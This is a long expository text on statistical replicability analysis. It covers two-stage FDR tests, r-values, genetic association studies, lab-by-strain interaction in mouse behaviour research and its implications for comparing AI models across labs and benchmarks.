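The two-stage test has a separate threshold for each study. Let *m* be the number of hypotheses in the primary study, *R*₁ the number retested, and *q* the false discovery rate that the analyst will accept. The analyst splits *q* into a part *q*₁ for errors in the primary study and a remainder for errors in the follow-up. To be on a list of *r* replicated findings, a hypothesis must meet both of these conditions:

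- primary p-value ≤ *r* × *q*₁ / *m*
- follow-up p-value ≤ *r* × (*q* − *q*₁) / *R*₁

The analyst then takes the largest *r* for which exactly *r* hypotheses meet both.

For the hippocampus data, with *q* at 0.05 and an even split, the thresholds are *r* × 10⁻⁸ and *r* × 0.005. With *r* = 1, MSRB3 qualifies. With *r* = 2, WIF1 narrowly misses because its primary p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ is above the threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Only two variants qualify with *r* = 3, and only three with *r* = 5. The list therefore contains only MSRB3. HRK has by far the best follow-up result, but its primary result is weaker than it looks, because 2.5 million variants with no effect would produce an average of 0.12 p-values that small.

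The split matters here. If the analyst sets *q*₁ to 0.04 instead of 0.025, WIF1 qualifies and HRK lands exactly on the threshold. Bogomolov and Heller therefore tell analysts to choose the split before the analysis. (For this example they used a stricter version of the test, which limits the probability of making even one false claim. MSRB3 was the only variant to pass that too.)

The primary p-value has to be small enough to account for all *m* candidates, because the researchers chose the variant from among them. The follow-up p-value only has to account for the *R*₁ variants retested, because the researchers chose those without looking at the follow-up data. If a variant has no effect in the follow-up population, a small primary p-value that arose by chance doesn't make a small follow-up p-value more likely, and only *R*₁ variants can produce a small follow-up p-value by chance.

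This makes the test much less demanding than the usual procedure of applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the larger of the two p-values. Suppose a primary study tests a million variants, a follow-up retests 200, and one variant has p-values of 0.025/1,000,000 and 0.025/200. It passes the two-stage test even if no other variant does. Its larger p-value is 0.000125, and with a million hypotheses Benjamini–Hochberg would accept the variant only if at least 2,500 variants did as well or better, which is impossible because the follow-up retested only 200.

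### Why correcting each study separately fails

In the earlier example, where 500 effects existed only in one lab and 500 only in the other, every finding that appeared on both labs' lists was a false replication claim. Bogomolov and Heller show that the same thing can happen when a follow-up study tests hypotheses selected from the primary study, and that the FDR for replication can reach 1. Using a stricter level in each study doesn't solve the problem.

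The problem arises because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes more lenient as the number of findings grows. The 500 effects that are real only in the primary study make that study's threshold lenient enough to admit a few flukes. The 500 effects then drop out in the follow-up study, but the flukes pass easily because they happen to be real effects there.

In the two-stage test, *r* counts only hypotheses that pass in both studies, so effects that fail to replicate can't loosen the threshold. Every possible claim in the extreme example is false, so an FDR of 5% requires making no claims in at least 95% of repetitions, and the two-stage test meets this requirement.

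The extreme example is artificial, but Bogomolov and Heller also simulated 1,000 hypotheses, of which 80% had no effect in either study, 10% had an effect only in the first, and 10% had an effect only in the second. The FDR of the separate-correction rule still rose to 0.4 when the effects were strong.

Correcting each study separately does work with the Bonferroni method, in which each study uses a fixed threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses. Bogomolov and Heller note in *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (2015) that this keeps the probability of making any false replication claim at or below 5%. However, the method requires both p-values for a finding to be very small.

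### What the theorem requires

Bogomolov and Heller prove that the two-stage test keeps the FDR for replication at or below *q*. The theorem holds for any number of hypotheses and effects of any size, under these conditions:

- The follow-up p-values are independent of the primary ones.
- The p-values within the primary study are independent of each other.
- The p-values within the follow-up study are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that they tend to rise and fall together.
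- The rule for choosing what to retest is stable, in a sense explained below.

The core of the proof adds up the expected contributions of false findings to the false share of the list. A hypothesis with no effect in the primary study has a chance of at most *r* × *q*₁/*m* of getting under the primary threshold, and if it gets onto a list of *r* findings, it makes up 1/*r* of that list. Its expected contribution is therefore at most *q*₁/*m*. There are at most *m* such hypotheses, so together they contribute at most *q*₁. By the same reasoning, hypotheses with an effect only in the primary study contribute at most *q* − *q*₁, since at most *R*₁ of them reach the follow-up. The expected false share is therefore at most *q*.

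Genetic data violate the second condition because neighbouring variants are correlated. To allow for any kind of dependence within the primary study, the analyst can multiply *m* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. In a study of Crohn's disease with 635,547 variants, that factor is 13.94, and it reduces the number of replicated variants from 36 to 21. The researchers considered only variants with primary p-values below a fixed cut-off, which allows a milder correction that leaves 23.

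Bogomolov and Heller suspect that genetic studies don't need these corrections. They simulated studies with realistic inheritance patterns in a European and a Chinese population, and the uncorrected test had an average false discovery proportion of about 0.01, well under the permitted 0.05. This is good evidence for genetics, but not for data with other kinds of dependence. Neither correction helps if the two studies depend on each other.

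### Which selection rules are stable

A selection rule is stable if changing the primary p-value of one selected hypothesis never changes which other hypotheses are selected, as long as that hypothesis stays selected. The proof needs stability because the follow-up threshold depends on *R*₁, the number of hypotheses selected. Under an unstable rule, a p-value that is low by chance could also change how many other hypotheses are selected, and so change the follow-up threshold for its own hypothesis.

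| Rule for choosing what to retest | Stable? |
|---|---|
| Every p-value below a cut-off fixed in advance | yes |
| The *k* smallest p-values, with *k* fixed in advance | yes |
| Everything that Bonferroni or ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg accepts | yes |
| Everything that an adaptive procedure accepts, meaning one that first estimates the share of true nulls from the same p-values | no |
| Every p-value up to ten times the smallest one | no |

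In the last case, a slightly higher p-value for the top finding would raise the cut-off and admit other findings. Stopping by eye where the list "seems to tail off" has the same defect. A stable rule can still be quite specific. The Crohn's researchers took the two smallest p-values from each of 63 genome regions, a rule that Bogomolov and Heller count as valid.

A stable rule may still select too few hypotheses for retesting, which misses effects that would have replicated, or too many, which makes the follow-up threshold stricter for all of them. Bogomolov and Heller recommend retesting the hypotheses that Benjamini–Hochberg selects at level *q*₁, because the basic test can never declare any others replicated.

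Geneticists may be too strict when they choose which findings to retest. A high replication rate can simply mean that researchers retested only the findings with the strongest evidence. In *A Powerful Statistical Framework for Generalization Testing in GWAS*, Sofer, Heller and colleagues (2016) retested variants associated with total cholesterol in Hispanic and Latino participants, using a large study of white people. With the usual p-value cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸, they retested 15 regions of the genome and all 15 replicated. With a cut-off of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, they retested 89 and 27 replicated, so the success rate fell to 30% but the number of replicated regions nearly doubled.

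### r-values and a kidney disease

The two-stage test gives a yes or no for each finding at one chosen FDR. *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings* (Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini, 2014) instead gives each finding an r-value, the lowest FDR at which an analyst can call it replicated. The paper recommends reporting r-values next to the usual p-values.

Their main example is IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. Researchers tested 444,882 variants in Han Chinese participants and retested 61. With an even split of the permitted error, the r-values take three steps:

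1. Multiply the primary p-value by 2 × 444,882 and the follow-up p-value by 2 × 61. The larger product is the variant's score.
2. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and divide each by its rank.
3. A variant's r-value is the smallest result among its own and those of all variants with higher scores.

The table shows the seven leading variants. The last two columns are for a version of the method that assumes a minimum share of variants with no effect in either study.

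| Gene | Primary p-value | Follow-up p-value | Score | Score ÷ rank | r-value, no assumption | r-value, at least 50% null in both | r-value, at least 80% null in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-DQA/B | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| HLA-A | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| HLA-DRB1 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
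| DEFA | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| MTMR3 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.205 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| MPDU1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.491 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| TNFSF13 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.335 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.100 | 0.041 |

The other 54 variants all have r-values of 1. They include the two that seemed most likely to replicate based on the primary study alone, where they had the smallest p-values of all 61 (3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁹). Their follow-up p-values were 0.82 and 0.97.

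An r-value describes the list that a finding would join, so it can change when other findings do. An r-value of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean that the finding has a 4% chance of being false. HLA-A, for example, has a score of 0.045 but an r-value of 0.022, because another variant ranks ahead of it.

At an FDR of 5%, five variants count as replicated if the analyst makes no assumption about how many variants have no effect in either study, six if the analyst assumes that at least 50% have none, and seven if the analyst assumes at least 80%. A variant with no effect in either study needs a low p-value by chance in both to get onto the list, so such variants account for very few false claims. If most variants are like this, the analyst can use a higher threshold for the primary p-value without exceeding the permitted FDR. At 80%, the primary threshold for a list of a given length is about 4.5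 times as high as with no assumption.

The researchers can't estimate this share from their data because they retested only 61 variants. Heller and colleagues consider 80% a cautious guess for a whole-genome screen. Under the threshold formula, MPDU1 qualifies only if the share is at least about 40%, and TNFSF13 only if it is at least about 76%. Heller and Yekutieli estimated that 89% to 98% of variants had no effect in each of the diabetes studies, which implies a share of at least 78% for any two of them. So both extra findings are plausible, but TNFSF13 has little margin. If the true share is lower than the assumed one, the theorem doesn't apply.

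The assumption can greatly affect how many replicated effects a study detects. In simulations with a weak primary study and a strong follow-up, Heller and colleagues detected 17% of replicated effects with no assumption and 39% when they assumed a share of 80% (the true share was 90%). In comparisons of AI models, where real differences are common, an analyst would need to assume a much lower share, perhaps 0.

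### Crohn's disease and diabetes

With the 80% assumption, Heller and colleagues found that 52 of the 126 retested Crohn's variants had replicated, or 34 with the full correction for dependence in the primary study. The 52 include all 30 variants that the original researchers had described as convincingly replicated using an informal method, a Bonferroni correction on the follow-up p-values alone. The formal method found 22 more, mainly because Bonferroni is so strict.

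The method's results differ more from those of pooling. One variant on chromosome 3 had a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the primary study and 0.19 in the follow-up. Its pooled p-value is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the customary standard for a genome-wide discovery, but its r-value is 0.53. Bogomolov and Heller's simulation of a European and a Chinese population suggests that such cases can be common. Pooling the two studies identified an average of 393 variants as associated. Only 6% had no association in either population, but 78% had no replicated association.

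In the diabetes example, researchers tested more than two million variants, retested 68 of them, and then retested 11 of those in a second follow-up with over 57,000 participants. None of the 11 replicated from the primary study to the follow-ups. Their primary p-values were all above 10⁻⁵, and chance alone would produce about 20 p-values below 10⁻⁵ among two million variants.

But Heller and colleagues then treated the first follow-up as the primary study. It tested only 68 hypotheses, so moderate p-values could count as evidence, and five of the 11 variants replicated in the second follow-up. They assumed nothing about the share of nulls, because researchers already believed that most of the 68 were real. A screen that is too weak to provide evidence of its own can therefore still supply hypotheses for two better studies.

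### When both studies test everything

When two groups have each tested the full set of hypotheses, Bogomolov and Heller suggest running the two-stage test twice, with each study as the primary one in turn. Each run gets half the permitted error, and a finding is accepted if it passes either run. In their simulation, this found 78 replicated variants on average, compared with 29 for Benjamini–Hochberg applied to the larger of each variant's two p-values.

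An analyst could also name one study as primary, but should do so before seeing the results. The test found 76 variants with the European study as primary and 41 with the Chinese study as primary. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) points out that when different investigators run two studies, one study probably came first, which often determines which is primary.

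In Bogomolov and Heller's 2015 method, the analyst selects promising hypotheses separately in each study, keeps those selected in both, and corrects each study's p-values for the number selected in the other. This is valid because if a hypothesis has no effect in one study, its p-value there is unrelated to what happened in the other. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and the analyst selects 50 in each study. To keep the probability of any false claim at 5%, both p-values must be at most 0.025/50, or 0.0005. Bonferroni on the larger p-value would require 0.00005.

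### The direction of the effect

A replicated effect should have the same direction in both studies. In a single study, a researcher who doesn't know the direction in advance has to correct for testing both directions, usually by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value. Heller, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Testing for replicability in a follow-up study*, prove that the two-stage test doesn't require this correction. The analyst takes the one-sided p-values from both studies for the direction observed in the primary study, and computes r-values as before. The FDR then also counts claims with the wrong direction as false.

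Suppose a variant has no effect in the primary study and a positive effect in the follow-up. An analyst would falsely claim that a positive effect replicated only if misled by chance in the primary study, and that a negative effect replicated only if misled by a follow-up result in the opposite direction to the real effect. The two-stage test already allows for errors in both studies, so it covers both cases without a further penalty.

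Researchers already use directional tests of this kind. *Genome-wide association study of red blood cell traits in Hispanics/Latinos* took variants from published studies, mostly of people of European ancestry, and required evidence of an association in the same direction in both the original and new studies.

With more than two studies, the doubling is sometimes necessary. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, ask, for a single hypothesis, whether at least *r* of *n* studies have effects in the same direction. For each direction, they multiply the *r*th smallest one-sided p-value by *n* − *r* + 1. They prove that the analyst can use the smaller of the two results without doubling it if *r* is greater than (*n* + 1)/2, and also for two out of three studies.

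The doubling can matter when *r* is small. If 20 studies include one with a huge positive effect, one with a huge negative effect and 18 with no effect, no two have real effects in the same direction. But a fluke in any of the 18 will match the direction of one of the two real effects. Without the doubling, a test for "at least two in the same direction" that is meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time will be wrong about 17% of the time, by Djordjilović and colleagues' formula.

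Their result also lets an analyst find out how many studies agree instead of choosing *r* in advance. Suppose five labs compare two models and get one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, all for the same direction. The analyst first tests "at least four of five", which gives a p-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and then "all five", which gives 0.30. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that at least four of the labs have a real effect in that direction. The fifth might have no effect, or one in the opposite direction. For many hypotheses tested in several studies at once, the standard approach is still to run the analysis once for each direction at half the error rate, and Djordjilović and colleagues leave open whether that is necessary.

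## Mouse behaviour in several laboratories and labs as a source of variation

A finding that has replicated in four out of five labs may still fail to replicate in a sixth. The chance of failure depends on how much the effect varies between labs, and scientists who study mouse behaviour have a way to measure that variation.

Scientists who study mouse behaviour compare inbred strains, each made up of nearly identical animals, to learn how genes affect behaviour. Some assumed without evidence that a lab's equipment and surroundings would affect every strain's scores equally, leaving the differences between strains unchanged, as one of the researchers who checked this recalls in *Mouse Behaviour*. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested eight strains on six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time, matching the apparatus, the protocols and many features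 of the environment. The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours, but for some tests the size of the difference depended on the lab. Crabbe and his colleagues warned that such experiments may give results "idiosyncratic to a particular laboratory".

Labs can even disagree about the direction of a difference. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011) reports a study in six labs, with 16 mice per strain in each. One measure was how often the mice stretched their bodies while exploring a raised maze. The strain that did this more in Giessen did it less in Munich. Heller and colleagues point out that two labs can get statistically significant results in opposite directions for the same two strains.

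### Lab-by-model interaction

Suppose one AI lab scores model A at 70% and model B at 60%, and another lab, with harder tasks, scores them at 50% and 40%. The second lab's scores are 20 points lower, but the gap is still 10 points. A lab effect that is the same for every model cancels out of the comparison. If a third lab uses a scaffold that suits B and scores the models at 50% and 55%, B leads by 5 points instead. Lab-by-model interaction is variation between labs in the measured difference between two models, beyond sampling noise. The same thing happens in the mouse studies, with strains in place of models.

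Kafkafi, Benjamini and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2005, after comparing eight strains on 17 measures in three labs. The usual analysis judges a difference between strains against the variation among mice of one strain in one lab. Their analysis also included the variation from the interaction between strain and lab, treating the three labs as a sample from a larger population of labs. *Hunting out the real uncertainty* (Benjamini, 2024) lists the results of both analyses. In the usual analysis, 15 of the 17 measures show a strain difference at p < 0.05, and all 15 survive the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate. In the stricter analysis, 11 measures show a difference at p < 0.05, and nine survive the procedure.

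That analysis needs data from several labs. Kafkafi, Golani and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing reproducibility in single-laboratory phenotyping experiments*, adapted it to a result from one lab by borrowing the interaction variance from earlier studies that several labs had run. The adjustment adds twice the interaction variance to the squared standard error of the difference:

adjusted standard error = √(standard error² + 2 × interaction variance)

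The variance counts twice because each of the two strains, or models, has its own chance interaction with the lab.

If a lab finds a 10-point gap between two AI models, with a standard error of 3 points, the z-score is 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3, and the one-sided p-value is 0.0004. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the adjusted standard error is √(9 + 2 × 16), or 6.4. The z-score then falls to about 1.6 and the p-value rises to 0.06.

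More tasks would hardly help. With unlimited tasks, the 9 would shrink to zero but the 32 would remain, so the z-score could not exceed 1.8. If the lab tripled its tasks and found the same gap, the z-score would be 1.7. If three labs each ran the original number of tasks and found an average gap of 10 points, the z-score would be 2.7. This is why Benjamini prefers many small studies to a few large ones.

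### A test on 152 mouse results

Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved*, checked whether the adjustment identifies the single-lab results that replicate in other labs. They took 152 comparisons between strains from five published studies and repeated them in three labs, one at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States and two at Tel Aviv University. They deliberately avoided close coordination, so the labs differed in equipment, diet and details of protocol, as independent labs would.

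They called a comparison replicable if it was significant in an analysis of the three labs that allowed for interaction. This definition differs from "present in at least two labs". Under it, 53 of the 152 comparisons were replicable and 99 were not. The table shows how many of each counted as discoveries in the original single-lab data under three rules.

| Rule for the original result | Discoveries among the 99 non-replicable | Discoveries among the 53 replicable |
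|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 59 (60%) | 46 (87%) |
| p < 0.005 | 24 (24%) | 38 (72%) |
| p < 0.05 after the adjustment | 12 (12%) | 35 (66%) |

The adjustment removed 47 discoveries that did not replicate, but also 11 that did. A flat threshold of 0.005 also helped, but it let through twice as many non-replicable results as the adjustment. The adjustment has the advantage of being stricter for measures on which labs disagree more.

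However, the 12% is probably optimistic, because the same three labs were used both to estimate the interaction variance and to decide which results were replicable. Jaljuli and colleagues also ran the analysis without this overlap, using the interaction variance from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a large project with well-coordinated protocols. The consortium's data covered only 92 of the comparisons. With this variance, the share of non-replicable results that counted as discoveries fell from 51% to 24%, while the share of replicable results that did so fell only from 91% to 88%. With the three-lab variance, 10% of the non-replicable results and 61% of the replicable ones among those 92 counted as discoveries.

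Jaljuli and colleagues expected the consortium's figures to be too small, because labs that follow a common protocol disagree less than labs in general. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) make a related criticism in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*. They argue that standardisation makes results more specific to the standardised conditions, even though textbooks recommend it as a way to make results reproducible. If several AI labs agreed to use the same scaffold and prompts, their results would probably match better, but we would learn little about what a lab with another scaffold would find.

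(The verdicts themselves are uncertain too. An analysis of only three labs can easily miss a real difference, so some of the 99 may yet replicate.)

### Carrying the adjustment to a new lab

Labs may measure the same behaviour on different scales, so Jaljuli and colleagues divide the interaction's standard deviation by the standard deviation among animals within a group. For the body weight of female mice, the two standard deviations are about 0.8 and 1.4 grams, which gives a ratio of 0.57. A new lab multiplies this ratio by its own within-group standard deviation to get the interaction's standard deviation in its own units.

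With ten mice per group, a ratio of 0.57 roughly doubles the standard error of a difference. The ratio for the distance mice travel in an open arena was near or above 1, which more than triples the standard error.

The ratio would be much smaller in AI evaluations but could matter just as much. If two models each succeed on about half their tasks, the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is 50 points, so an interaction of 4 points gives a ratio of only 0.08. But with about 550 separate tasks per model, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 3 points, which is smaller than the interaction.

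A large ratio can come from the measuring instrument. Jaljuli and colleagues cite a study in which an anaesthetised mouse appeared to travel tens of metres because the tracking software did not smooth out small position errors. The time the mouse spent in the centre of the arena was unaffected, and the ratio for that measure in the three-lab experiment was about half the ratio for distance travelled. They recommend designing better measures rather than specifying the protocol in finer detail. An AI grader that misreads the way one model formats its answers would cause the same kind of interaction, and a better grader would remove it.

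The Mouse Phenome Database, a public archive of mouse studies, now offers the adjustment as an online tool. A user uploads one lab's data and selects at least three earlier sets of measurements collected under similar protocols and conditions (Bogue, Philip and colleagues, 2020, *Mouse Phenome Database*). The tool estimates the interaction from those sets and returns adjusted p-values next to the ordinary ones. A similar tool for AI would require labs to publish results for the same models on comparable tasks, including results that seemed uninteresting.

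### These labs or a new lab

Replicability analysis tests whether an effect is present in the labs that took part, or in a stated number of them. Statisticians call the labs in such an analysis "fixed". A random-lab model instead treats the labs as a sample from a population, which lets analysts make claims about labs that have not yet run the test.

The two can disagree. Suppose three labs each compare models A and B with a standard error of 3 points. The table gives one-sided p-values for three sets of results. Pooling assumes all three labs have the same true gap. The column for at least two labs uses the partial conjunction test, which pools all but the smallest p-value. The random-lab test is a simple t-test on the three gaps, which compares their average with the spread between labs.

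| Gaps found by the three labs | Pooled | Present in at least two labs | Random-lab test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 8 and 7 points | below 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 20, 1 and 0 points | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5, 4 and 3 points | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Gaps of 30, 8 and 7 points are strong evidence that A beats B in at least two of these labs. The random-lab test is not significant, though, because the gaps vary too much to reliably predict the gap in another lab. Gaps of 5, 4 and 3 points are weak evidence of replication, because no lab has strong evidence on its own. But these gaps are similar, so together they are good evidence that A is slightly better on average across labs of this kind.

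When labs measure gaps of 20, 1 and 0 points, their disagreement is a reason to avoid pooling the results. The pooled standard error allows only for sampling noise, so the p-value of 0.00003 does not reflect that disagreement. Pooling also gives more weight to labs with more data. If one lab ran 10,000 tasks and another ran 200, the first would get about 98% of the weight, and the pooled result would depend largely on its scaffold.

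A significant random-lab result is still a claim about an average, and individual labs can depart from it. In the earlier example with a 10-point gap, a standard error of 3 and an interaction of 4, there is about a 12% chance that the true gap in the next lab goes the other way. (This assumes that no average gap was more plausible than another beforehand.)

### Are AI labs exchangeable?

An analyst who treats labs as draws from one population must regard them as exchangeable, meaning that their names give no information about which will find a larger effect. Replicability analysis doesn't need this assumption, which is separate from the exchangeability of hypotheses in the diabetes model. If a developer and a government institute both find that A beats B, the finding holds in both places even if the two have little in common.

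The assumption that labs are exchangeable is doubtful for AI labs. A developer knows how to get the best performance from its own model, so it might find a larger advantage for that model than an outside lab would. Differences in elicitation alone can lead two labs to score the same model differently, as happened with OpenAI's o3. An analyst could add a term for whether a lab built one of the models and otherwise treat labs as exchangeable, but three or four labs would provide too little data to estimate the term well.

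Mouse labs weren't a random sample either. Benjamini acknowledges that none of his group's studies had one, but thinks it is still better to treat labs as random than as fixed. He also revives a compromise by the statistician John Tukey, who suggested an error term between the two:

error term = fixed term + *c* × (random term − fixed term)

Tukey's idea came from sampling without replacement. If only six labs could run a certain test and three of them did, half the population would already be sampled, so by that reasoning *c* would be 0.5. If all six took part and future labs didn't matter, *c* would be 0. The idea suits AI, where few groups have the access and money to test the most capable models. But labs change their scaffolds and graders, so even the same six labs may effectively be a new population a year later.

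In replicability analysis, as in any conceptual replication, differences between labs in test set and elicitation make a positive result more convincing and a negative one harder to interpret. In a random-lab model, the same differences increase the interaction variance, which makes significance harder to reach but gives a more realistic forecast for a lab with a different set-up. The labs' gaps must also be on a common scale, because a gap between 50% and 55% may not be equivalent to one between 94% and 99%.

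Neither approach can separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the scaffold if every lab uses its own of each. Labs would have to exchange tasks and scaffolds and run each scaffold on each test set.

### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models, which could include labs as one more source of variation. These models group results into levels, such as attempts within questions and questions within subjects, and estimate how much the results vary at each level. They also use partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with little data towards those of similar groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes hierarchical models as well established in the natural and social sciences but largely absent from AI evaluation practice.

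*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software package for fitting hierarchical models, released by Britain's AI Security Institute. In one example, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 66%. It would treat labs the same way, so a lab with a huge test set would not dominate the result.

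The hierarchy in Luettgau and colleagues' paper has levels for models, domains, subdomains, items and repeated attempts, but none for evaluation labs. They say that an analyst can add the effects of testing conditions and scaffolds, and a lab term could be added in the same way.

Their rule for treating two models as performing equally would cause trouble in a comparison of labs. The rule is met if the narrower of the models' two uncertainty intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A lab with few tasks has wide intervals, which can easily contain a narrower one even when the models differ. That lab would then report equivalence because it had too little data to detect the difference.

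The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the distinction between fixed and random to questions. Its announcement, *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, just as two mouse strains can differ reliably in three particular labs but not across labs in general. NIST describes dividing the variation in results into a part between questions and a part within them, where a model answers the same question inconsistently, but it doesn't describe a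 part for labs.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats language models as fixed effects, and questions and their subjects as random effects. He compared six small models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple testing, and three did afterwards. His analysis has no lab effect either, so none of the three projects estimates how much a comparison would change in another lab.

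His first attempt shows how an analyst could add labs and still miss the problem. He initially included a random effect for subject category alone, and it did almost nothing to the comparisons between models, because a hard subject lowers every model's score. A random effect for lab alone would cancel out for the same reason. The analyst has to include the lab-by-model interaction:

score = model + lab + lab-by-model interaction + question + noise

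Several labs must test the same models to estimate that interaction. Two labs and two models provide only one difference between gaps. Even if sampling noise were negligible, an estimated interaction of 4 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 points to more than 100. If the two labs tested the same ten models, the range would narrow to between 2.8 and 7.3 points. However many models they test, only results from more labs can show whether these two labs are typical.

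## Language-processing algorithms compared on many datasets

Few AI findings have results from many labs, but one lab often has results from many datasets. Researchers who build a language-processing program usually compare it with a rival on texts in several languages or genres, and report how often it won. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, treated each dataset as a study and used replicability analysis to decide how many of those wins to believe. Their co-author Marina Bogomolov had developed the two-stage test with Heller. The programs they compared are now obsolete, but the same calculations apply to any two AI models tested on several benchmarks.

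Researchers at the time usually counted the datasets on which the difference was significant at p < 0.05. Dror and colleagues wanted a count with a statistical guarantee and a way to identify the datasets it included.

### From a test to a count

They started from the partial conjunction test, which *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) traces to earlier work by Benjamini and Heller. With datasets in place of studies, it tests whether algorithm A is better than algorithm B on at least *u* of *N* datasets. After discarding the *u* − 1 smallest p-values, the analyst combines the rest, from p₍ᵤ₎ up to the largest, p₍N₎, in one of two ways:

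- Bonferroni: p = (*N* − *u* + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎
- Fisher: p = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(*N* − *u* + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 × (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎)

The Bonferroni version uses only the smallest remaining p-value, which it multiplies by the number of p-values remaining. It is valid however the datasets are related. The Fisher version uses all the remaining p-values, but it requires independent datasets.

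To get a count, the analyst tests *u* = 1, then *u* = 2, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above 0.05. The count is the last *u* that passed. This is a lower bound, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true number.

One comparison was between Mate and Redshift, two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence), on seven genres of English. Mate scored higher in all seven, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the published p-values.

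| Better on at least *u* of 7 | Smallest p-value kept | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 (news magazines) | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0376 (newswire) | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.0823 (web text) | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0912 (telephone conversations) | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.0969 (pivot text) | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.0979 (broadcast conversations) | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.1662 (broadcast news) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

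Simple counting gives two genres where Mate has an advantage, Bonferroni gives one, and Fisher gives five. Fisher's count is higher because the five non-significant p-values all lie between 0.08 and 0.17. None of them is convincing alone, but five independent p-values that low would be unusual if Mate had no advantage in any of those genres.

Fisher's method doesn't identify the five genres, and picking the five with the smallest p-values would not guarantee any limit on the chance of error. To identify datasets, Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*N*, the next with 0.05/(*N* − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of wrongly identifying any dataset to at most 5%. Here, the procedure identifies news magazines as the only genre in which Mate is better, although Fisher's method indicates that there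 are at least five.

### A hundred datasets with no difference

Dror and colleagues simulated 100 independent datasets on which two algorithms performed equally well, so any win was false. They report that simple counting produced at least one false win in 96.3% of 1,000 runs, compared with 2.1% for the Fisher method and 0.1% for the Bonferroni method.

These figures are lower than they should be. With simple counting, the chance that at least one of 100 such p-values falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, as the paper calculates. Fisher and Bonferroni should each overclaim about 5% of the time, which is their permitted error rate. The reported percentages probably leave out runs with a single false win, since the chance of two or more is 96.3% for simple counting and about 0.1% for Bonferroni. Simple counting is still far worse than the alternatives.

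The researchers then made two groups of 33 datasets correlated, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 between their test statistics, and left the other 34 datasets independent. Fisher's method now overclaimed in 23.4% of runs and Bonferroni's in 4.6%. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, so when one algorithm does better by chance across correlated datasets, the method counts much of the same luck several times.

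### Sixteen languages out of 23

Dror and colleagues applied the three counts to five published comparisons. The table gives the results at the 5% level.

| Task and algorithms | Datasets | Simple count | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing: Mate against spaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing: Mate against Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Tagging parts of speech: MIMICK against CHAR→TAG | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
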